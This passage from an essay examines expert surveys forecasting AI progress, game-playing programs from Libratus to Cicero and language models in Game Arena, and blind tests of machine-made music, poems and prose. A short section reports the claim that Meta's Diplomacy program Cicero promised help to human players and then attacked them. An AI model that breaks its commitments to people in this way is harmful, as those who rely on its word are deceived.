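Levermore scored the forecasts for the 32 tasks as of February 2023. He used only the answers that gave years for fixed probabilities, because the other answers gave probabilities for fixed periods, and the shortest period, ten years, had not yet ended. He judged that machines had publicly done ten of the tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine.

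The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. Levermore calculated that they would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27) or to be done 1.5 times as soon (0.29). He concluded that they had done fairly well.

The researchers were good at estimating how many tasks machines would do, but not which ones. Machines did ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the tasks and gave each one a 31% chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, which is about the same as the researchers' score. But picking 31% would have required hindsight, so the researchers deserve credit for the total.

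Levermore warns that his method is hard on the researchers, because he rounded each forecast down to the last stated probability. For example, they gave machines a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten. He counted this as 10% at five and a half years. Machines had done the task by then, so the squared error was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A straight line between the two points would give a forecast of about 24% and a squared error of 0.58. But drawing such lines for all 32 tasks also raises the error on tasks machines had not done, and the overall score stays at about 0.22.

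The errors have a pattern. Six tasks to which his method gave only a 10% chance came true:

- writing simple Python code
- transcribing speech
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game
- making a video of a scene from a new angle

He judged that four tasks given at least an even chance had not come true: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning half of the Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Shortly after AlphaGo's win, researchers therefore expected too much of machines in games and too little in language. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell whether AlphaGo made them optimistic about games or they had always been so.

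Levermore's verdicts on the tasks are partly subjective, and stricter judges accept fewer successes. Zhang and colleagues counted only two milestones as met by January 2022, the poker game and the full set of Atari games. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, with a wide margin of error, so the forecast total was roughly right by this stricter standard too. But Levermore marked the Atari task as not done, so the two assessments disagree even about a test with published scores.

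### Forecasting things that had already happened

In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 forecasts. He counted six tasks that machines had done before the 50% year and six that they had done after it. His favourite forecast was for the history essay, which the researchers had put at 2023 and which ChatGPT could write by then. But the 2023 date came from the question wording that produced earlier dates. The forecast pooled over both wordings was 2026, so this success is partly due to the choice of wording.

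Alexander then checked the 2022 survey, in which the researchers did much worse. They predicted that machines would win at poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also predicted that machines would write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images into groups in 2025, but Alexander judged that machines had done both in 2021. Grace and colleagues had kept every task on the list, even those machines had already done, so that the surveys would match. Some researchers may have assumed that machines had not yet done any of the listed tasks.

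Alexander tested that excuse with five tasks that he and his fellow judges credited to ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. No machine had yet done these tasks when the researchers answered, but the researchers predicted they would take another four to ten years.

He judged that nine tasks from the 2022 survey had been done by mid-2023, and complained that all nine came earlier than forecast. That complaint is weaker than it looks, because the earliest date forecast in the survey was 2024, so any task done by mid-2023 had to be early. His other figures are stronger evidence against the forecasts. Eight of the nine tasks were done before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance. With good forecasts, that would be expected for only about three of the 32 tasks. The correlation between the order in which researchers expected the tasks to be done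 and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

He suggests that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than calculating a date. This is a version of Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI about thirty years after the forecast is made. If "six years" just means "hard but not impossible", people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. If a machine then succeeds in 2023, the 2016 forecast will look nearly right and the 2022 forecast badly wrong.

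Under Platt's law, the forecast dates would have slipped by six years between the two surveys. The median slip was three years, which supports Alexander's explanation only in part, since some slippage was reasonable for tasks that were running late. His explanation also applies less well to HLMI, which was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, so the researchers as a group kept to roughly the same date.

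### Newer forecasts, 2025 and 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported that, as of early 2026, the survey that produced the 2047 date was still the most recent large survey of experts. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This was a preference rather than a forecast. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one.

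The best recent evidence on how opinions change comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity.

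| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The average ratings rose, but most people hardly changed theirs. A survey that asked different people each time could not have shown this. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

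LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. The overall chance is therefore 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% at around 2057. These overall figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

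That is ten years later than the HLMI date from 2023, although LEAP's AGI would not have to do any physical work. The two surveys had different respondents, and LEAP asked when the panel would agree, which could come well after the event, so the difference does not show that experts have become more pessimistic. Other groups expect much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for machines that beat people at every cognitive task, among forecasters who had taken part in its previous survey. They chose to enter a forecasting exercise about AI, so they are probably more interested in rapid progress than most conference authors. Their forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 had been about right.

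LEAP's short-term forecasts are easier to check, and some have proved too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that test results had also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations in the previous autumn's round.

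Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred and superforecasters had expected even less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The result suits Todd's views, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow. His ranking may not hold for future progress. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected models to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than its experts did.

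### Did the games change anyone's mind?

No poll asked the same researchers the same questions before and after AlphaGo's match, so the match's effect on their forecasts can't be properly tested. The nearest earlier poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined it as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in 2016, so we would expect their date to be later even if nobody had changed their mind.

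In 2017, after AlphaGo's win, Walsh surveyed AI researchers using a definition much closer to the older one, and their median forecast was 2061. The closest available comparison therefore shows later dates after the match. Zhang and colleagues found the same shift across the 19 surveys they knew of. Most pooled dates since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, compared with 2035 to 2050 for most earlier ones. The surveys drew on different groups of people, so these results don't prove that AlphaGo made anyone more pessimistic, but they also don't support the idea that the match brought forward expectations of general machine intelligence.

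The evidence after 2016 is better because the surveys asked matching questions. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, programs won at poker and mastered the Atari games, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year. Changing the method of combining individual forecasts moves that date by more than a year.

One reason may be that the researchers already expected some of these wins. They had forecast that a program would win at poker in 2020, and one did in 2019. An expected success should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is equally likely to come early or late, and sees a 95% chance that a program wins at poker by 2022 if HLMI comes early and an 85% chance if it comes late. A win then raises the chance of early HLMI from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. For a task with chances of 30% and 5%, success would raise it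 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. A flat HLMI date may therefore mean that researchers had already allowed for the games, rather than that they dismissed them.

But this cannot explain the Atari result, which came in 2020, about five years before the original pooled date. Researchers may not have connected such tasks with HLMI. In their 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when a person expected machines to do individual tasks and when that person expected HLMI.

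Language programs were a bigger surprise. ChatGPT did several things that researchers had expected to be years away, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. A chatbot is also more relevant to a forecast about every task, because one system can answer questions, write essays and produce code, whereas AlphaGo only played Go.

ChatGPT could explain the timing of the change, but so could other events. In the same year, many researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Grace and colleagues did not ask people why they had chosen their dates. They also did not follow the same individuals, so the surveys show that the pooled opinion changed but not how many people changed their minds.

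According to Alexander, the date that the forecasting site Metaculus gave for a fairly general AI moved much earlier around April 2022, when Google published a paper on a large language model called PaLM. The forecast then hardly reacted to ChatGPT or its successor, GPT-4. The PaLM paper indicated that models were still improving predictably as companies trained them with more computing power. The conference authors answered their survey at least two months after the paper came out, but their date was the same as in 2016. People following the technical results had apparently changed their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, while most researchers may have needed to see the product first.

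Public events can also change forecasts without adding much evidence. Alexander quotes a comment on the Metaculus forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, who wrote that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines" and discuss them with each other. Only 7.6% of the researchers in the 2023 survey said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. Widespread discussion of chatbots that year may have given the rest their first good reason to work out an answer. AlphaGo's match also drew wide attention, and AI researchers had seven weeks to reconsider their forecasts between the match and the 2016 survey.

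## Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy: hidden information and negotiation

Both players in a game of Go can see the whole board. People who bargain, compete in business or fight wars usually know things their opponents don't, so critics could fairly object that AlphaGo had solved an unusually tidy problem. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, wrote that hidden cards make the techniques used for chess and Go ineffective in poker. In the video game StarCraft II, players also act continuously, and each sees only part of the map. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in ordinary language with rivals who may be lying. By the end of 2022, programs could play all three at least as well as strong human players.

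### Why a poker player has to bluff at random

Suppose the pot holds $100, and Ann is equally likely to hold a hand that beats Ben's or one that loses to it. Ann knows which, but Ben doesn't. Ann can bet $100 or not bet. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. If she does, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in $100 as well. Ann should always bet with a winning hand, but it is difficult to work out how often she should bet with a losing one.

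| How often Ann bluffs with a losing hand | Ben's best reply to a bet | Ann's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | $50 |
| Always | Always call | $50 |
| Half the time, at random | Calling and folding are equally good | $75 |

If Ann never bluffs, Ben folds to every bet and Ann wins $100 half the time. If Ann always bluffs, Ben calls every bet, so Ann gains $200 with a winning hand and loses $100 with a losing one. But if Ann bluffs with half her losing hands, she averages $75 a hand whether Ben always calls or always folds. When he calls, she gains $200 with a winning hand and loses an average of $50 with a losing one. When he folds, she gains $100 with a winning hand and an average of $50 with a losing one.

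Ann's bluffs also have to be unpredictable. If she bluffed with every second losing hand and Ben noticed, he could call when a bluff was due and fold otherwise, and her average would fall back to $50.

A chess move is equally good however often a player makes it, but in poker "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played", as Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. A poker player's best reply also depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards, so a program can't analyse one position in isolation, as a chess program does.

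### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play the two-player form of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Researchers had nearly solved a version with fixed bet sizes, but that has only about 10<sup>13</sup>. Libratus worked in three stages:

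1. Before the match, it computed a rough strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes. The simplified game also grouped similar hands together, reducing 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million. Libratus played this game against itself and kept a "regret" score for each action. Suppose folding would have gained nothing, calling 30 chips and raising 60, and it had been choosing each a third of the time. Its average was 30, so the regret for raising went up by 30 and the regret for folding went down by 30. In later games it would raise more often.
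2. During a hand, usually from the third betting round, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. It tried to leave the opponent no better off, with any possible cards, than under the rough strategy.
3. Each night, it worked out replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most and that its rough strategy did not cover.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this game and competed for shares of $200,000. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand, and Libratus won about 17,600 of them in total. It also beat each of the four players individually.

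Another program, DeepStack, had beaten professionals around the same time. Brown and Sandholm objected that those players did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack to be stronger than earlier poker programs.

Libratus learned to bluff without any records of human games, though many people think of bluffing as psychology. It also made almost no attempt to find and exploit its opponents' habits, because a player who does that becomes exploitable too. Susskind's point that a machine need not work as people do applies even more clearly to Libratus than to AlphaGo, which started from human games.

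In a two-player game, a perfectly balanced strategy cannot lose on average. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, so it was unclear whether the method would work at an ordinary poker table. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker in 2019. It looked only a few moves ahead and assumed that each opponent might then continue in any of four styles. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm estimated that computing its basic strategy would cost under $150 in rented computer time, so its success, unlike AlphaGo's, depended little on expensive hardware.

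### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. They can see only the areas near their own units, and a choice made in the first few minutes may decide a battle much later. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced in November 2016 that they would open StarCraft II to AI researchers.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes DeepMind's program. A neural network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. Different versions of it then played each other in a league. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a program trained by simple self-play may go in circles, forgetting how to beat older versions of itself as it learns to beat the latest.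 DeepMind therefore trained some versions only to find weaknesses in the main ones, which then learned to correct those weaknesses.

In January 2019 DeepMind announced that early versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each, though Wünsch had not played his usual race (one of the game's three armies). Critics said the program had won through superhuman speed. DeepMind replied that it made about 280 actions per minute on average, fewer than either professional. But that average included short bursts in large battles, when the program gave precise commands much faster than a person could.

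The other complaint was that AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind answered that the program shifted its attention about as often as a professional does, but also trained a version that had to use the camera. Komincz beat that version in a live game the same month.

For the final test, DeepMind required AlphaStar to view the game through the camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing on Blizzard's public servers, it ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the three races. These limits addressed most of the complaints about speed and view, but the result was more modest than AlphaGo's. In a population of 100,000 players, 200 could have been better. That supports Levermore's later conclusion that machines had not met the survey's StarCraft milestone of beating the best players half the time.

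### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. Self-play alone is not enough, because playing only with copies of itself does not train a program to negotiate in a way that people understand.

By then Brown had moved to Meta, where he helped build Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero combined a language model with a planner. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and chose moves that would work well against those predictions. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would harm Cicero's position.

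Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one player was a program. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share would be 14.3%.

The setting was narrow, since the league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn and the opponents were strangers playing under made-up names. Cicero's good results also don't show how much its negotiating contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games and found that Cicero usually outplayed people tactically but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues later found AI more persuasive than debate champions, but debate, unlike Diplomacy, doesn't require keeping an ally for several hours.

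Meta had also described Cicero as largely honest. Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), citing games in which it promised help and then attacked. Cicero's developers said its messages matched its plan when it sent them, but the plan could change afterwards. That is a better defence against the charge of deliberate lying than against the charge of unreliability.

### Why these wins changed fewer minds

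Nobody seems to have compared how much news coverage these programs and AlphaGo received. The best indirect evidence is the 2022 survey, in which AI researchers still treated a win at poker as a future event. The list of tasks may have misled some of them, but others had probably not heard of Libratus or Pluribus.

The dates in the 2016 survey show that researchers already expected machines to win at poker and StarCraft, so the wins gave them little reason to change their views. There was even less reason for people who had concluded from AlphaGo that learning programs would go on to beat humans at other games.

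These results were also harder to describe than those in chess and Go. Lee Sedol resigned in front of a worldwide audience, whereas Libratus's win was an average over 120,000 hands, and AlphaStar and Cicero did not beat a champion. A history in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls Deep Blue's win a landmark and AlphaGo's a breakthrough, but says only that AlphaStar "rivaled top professional players".

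Cicero's timing was also unlucky. It combined language with strategy at a level no earlier game program had reached, and might have surprised people more than another win at cards. But Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT came out.

### General-purpose models at the same games

Each of the four programs could play only the game its developers had built it for. Language models can attempt any game described to them, but at first they played badly. In late 2022, ChatGPT made "elementary blunders and illegal moves" at chess, according to The Spectator.

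In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, opened Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game of secret roles and accusations, in February 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) justified the additions with the old objection to Go, that chess is a game of perfect information and "the real world is not".

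Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player poker in Game Arena. They dealt each set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. GPT-5.2's margin was three times as large as Libratus's, but Libratus played top professionals. The Game Arena models played only each other, so these results don't show how any of them would do against a professional or a specialised poker program.

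A model's skill at one game was a poor guide to its skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of these models at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too many hands. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, found the same pattern with newer models in November. Gemini 3.5 Flash came sixth of 39 at chess and last of 28 at poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 was second from last at chess but twelfth at poker. If these games measured one general ability to think strategically, the rankings should have been more similar.

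ChessBenchLLM makes it possible to compare language models with human chess players. It rates the models on the scale of Lichess, a popular chess site, by having them play engines whose strength on that site is known. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, has the highest rating of any language model, at 2243. The site converts this to about 2130 on the scale used for international tournaments, the level of a strong club player. The best human players are rated a little above 2800, and specialised engines are stronger still. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2800 would score about 98 points in a hundred games against Gemini 4 Carbon.

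That estimate rests on only 13 games, with a margin of error of about 200 points either way. Chess ratings for language models also depend heavily on the test. Plomecka and colleagues rate GPT-5.5 about 415 points above GPT-5.2, while ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-5.5 more than 500 points below GPT-5.2. Models have at least become better at following the rules. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-4, from 2023, made a legal move on the first attempt 87% of the time, and Gemini 4 Carbon does so 99.8% of the time.

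*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes small specialised programs that also beat language models, in this case two open-source ones at a card game with hidden hands. The programs trained by playing each other in a league, much as AlphaStar did.

Part of the gap comes from the conditions of these tests. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave the models no tools, so each had to work out its moves from a written description of the game. A model that could run software would beat any human at chess by copying an engine's moves, although its own chess would be no better.

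## Writing, music and pictures: tests of machine creativity

Many people expected machines to take over creative work last, partly because a program can learn from its wins and losses in poker or StarCraft, but poems, songs and pictures have no final score. In 2013, Frey and Osborne listed creativity among the bottlenecks to automation. People who called creative work safe have usually argued that it depends on novelty, taste or lived experience.

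The argument from novelty is that a computer only follows its program, so it can't produce anything really new. The argument from taste is that a computer can't tell which of its new ideas are any good. The philosopher Margaret Boden took a mild version of this view in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), predicting that generating ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. The argument from lived experience, which Hofstadter made about music, is that art expresses what its maker has felt, and a computer hasn't felt anything.

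### Three kinds of creativity

These arguments are hard to test while "creative" can mean almost anything. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable, and divided it into three kinds:

| Kind | Human example | What AI had done by 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways | Shakespeare describing sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve | Punning riddles, such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." |
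| Exploring an existing style | Most of what professional artists and scientists do | Music in the style of Bach, and drawings that galleries exhibited |
| Transforming a style by changing one of its basic rules | Kekulé proposing that benzene is a ring, when chemists thought of carbon molecules as strings | Images radically unlike earlier ones, but hardly a lasting new style |

Boden thought combining ideas was the easiest kind of creativity for people and the hardest for AI. A computer can combine ideas endlessly, but few of the results are interesting, and picking those out takes vast knowledge of the world. To see why Shakespeare's image of sleep knitting up the "sleeve of care" works, a reader has to know that knitting can mend a sleeve and that sleep relieves worry. Boden assumed, as Bar-Hillel had about translation, that someone would have to give a computer this knowledge explicitly,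 but language models pick up such associations from text.

She replied to the argument from novelty that a program may contain rules for changing its own rules. In 1991 Karl Sims wrote a program that randomly altered the instructions behind a set of images, and a person chose which ones to "breed" from. The pictures changed so much between generations that nobody could develop a style with the program. The sculptor William Latham used a program that allowed only small changes, and got images that he said he could never have imagined but that still looked like his own work. Both programs produced novelty easily but relied on a person to judge which images were good.

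Boden observed that psychologists' experiments on creativity almost always study combining ideas. A model's high score on a standard creativity test, which might ask for unusual uses of a brick, would therefore be weak evidence that it can explore or transform a style.

### Cope's program and Hofstadter's pessimism

The composer David Cope began writing a music program in 1981. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he was putting off other work and wanted the program to imitate his style badly enough to provoke him into composing. The program became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which composed in the style of whatever music Cope gave it.

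In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter sums up EMI's method as "chop up; reassemble". EMI looked for recurring patterns in a composer's works and rearranged fragments of those works under two constraints. Each voice had to flow from note to note much as in the originals, and each fragment had to appear in about the same place in the new piece as in the original. Hofstadter compares this to doing a jigsaw puzzle by matching both the shapes of the pieces and the picture on them.

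In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that composing programs would produce no "new kinds of beauty" for a long time. He called the idea that a cheap machine might soon turn out pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he found a mazurka by EMI in one of Cope's books and played it on his piano. It seemed to him to express something, and despite some reservations he was "truly shaken". He wrote in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin but would have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

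He then played audiences short pieces by Bach and by EMI, and about two-thirds of listeners usually recognised the real Bach. If those who couldn't tell guessed at random, only about a third could tell the difference, and another third guessed correctly by chance. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought an EMI mazurka was by Chopin and the real Chopin piece was by the computer. These were lecture-hall votes on a few short pieces, not controlled experiments, but the Eastman faculty were highly expert listeners.

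In Boden's terms, EMI explored existing styles but did not transform them. Its music is therefore evidence against Hofstadter's remark about Chopin and Bach, but not against his forecast about new kinds of beauty. It also partly weakens the argument from lived experience, because the mazurka shows that a program can produce expressive music without feelings or a life of its own. But EMI worked with fragments by people who had feelings, and the mazurka does not show that it could have produced such music without Chopin's work.

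After computers became good at chess, Hofstadter had decided that chess didn't require thought. He found it much harder to say the same of music. He dreaded having to conclude that Chopin, music or the human mind was "a lot shallower than I had ever thought". He also considered that EMI might have reproduced only the surface of Chopin's style, but he wasn't sure that anyone could separate surface from depth.

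By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about much more than music. In Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had once expected computers to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind. He listed what had shaken this belief: Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation, and systems that answered difficult questions and even wrote poetry. He described the trauma of watching "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and said "maybe the human mind is not so mysterious" as he had imagined, which is close to the conclusion he had dreaded most.

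Deep Blue is on that list even though Hofstadter at first explained away computer chess. After one success, a person may change only their opinion of the task. This becomes harder to keep doing after several successes at unrelated tasks, which seems to be what happened to Hofstadter.

Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than the interview suggests. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post, reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, while publicly criticising the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also did not entirely give up the argument from experience. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT 4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it.

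### Readers and machine writing

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people could not tell ChatGPT's poems from those of ten well-known poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. Participants who saw five real poems and five imitations did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. Other participants, who were not asked to guess the author, rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Ernest Davis (2024) describes the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* and disputes what it shows.

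Davis found the machine's poems easy to recognise. Nearly all had a regular beat, and most were in rhymed four-line stanzas. A simple rule based on stanza and rhyme correctly sorted about 88% of both the machine's poems and the poets'. Davis devised the rule after reading the poems, so it was bound to fit them fairly well, but it also classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. The imitations passed as human because participants didn't know what to look for. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

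Porter and Machery think readers preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. Davis agrees and cites an older example from the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. Many of them disliked a sonnet by John Donne and praised verse that George Orwell later called "spurious bombast". So readers' preferences in a blind test were a poor guide to critics' opinions long before machines wrote poems.

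A better test compared excerpts of literary prose and included expert readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of top American writing programmes and three AI models write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then saw one human excerpt and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with writing degrees and 516 others who had been to college. In a further round, the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors before it imitated them.

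| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Prompted model | Model trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, for style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained readers, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, for style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |

The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. Since readers had to choose one or the other, the ratio is the square of the odds that they chose the AI excerpt. The trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means odds of 0.36 to 1, so they chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time. They preferred the human writing by almost three to one, rather than by the "six- to eight-fold" margin the paper describes.

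Extra training reversed the experts' verdict, partly because it removed clichés. Their first verdict therefore reflected how the models wrote by default, not what they could do. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from models given extra training. General readers agreed with each other little more than chance, so the experts' choices are better evidence of quality.

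The test was still narrow, because readers judged only short excerpts and the writers were imitating someone else, which may not bring out their best work. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that language models could not yet keep a long story coherent on their own, but they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old.

### Listeners, viewers and the limits of passing as human

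In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) took machine-made songs that people had posted on a Reddit forum for Suno, a program that generates songs from written prompts. They paired these with songs by independent artists, collected before Suno existed. Each listener judged four pairs, and 308 listeners remained after the researchers excluded those who had failed an attention check or knew any of the songs.

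When listeners named one song in a pair as the machine's, they were right 53% of the time if the songs had been paired at random, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time if the songs were similar. This is probably because the remaining differences between similar songs, such as an artificial-sounding voice, stand out more. Listeners who had played an instrument for over ten years did better. Only 57% of answers named one song. The rest said that both or neither came from a machine, or that the listener couldn't tell. About 60% of the answers naming one song were right, so listeners identified the machine's song in about 34% of all answers (0.57 × 0.60).

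Results for pictures are similar. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found that participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more, though they might have liked a different selection of human images better. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviewed such studies and found that people are often no better than chance at recognising the output of newer systems, even when they feel certain.

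However, passing as human is a low standard. Figueiredo and colleagues mention that in the 1960s Michael Noll used a computer to imitate a Mondrian painting made of short lines, and people often couldn't tell which was which, but nobody concluded that computers could paint. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns against equating success in such tests with artistic success, and recommends them mainly for checking whether a piece fits a given style.

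People may also like a work that critics consider unimportant. Davis found no original thought or phrase, with one arguable exception, in the 50 machine poems that participants had preferred. The choices of Chakrabarty's trained readers are closer to a critic's judgement, but they were picking the better of two imitations, not judging whether either was important. Critics' opinions also take time to settle. Boden points out that van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime, and that whether a new style has value is a social judgement.

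These writing tests asked for work in an existing style, so they measured exploring and, to some extent, combining. They did not test whether a machine can produce a style that other artists adopt. People often cite AlphaGo's move 37 as a break with human convention, but Go has a final score that shows whether such a move worked.

### Machine-made songs and books on the market

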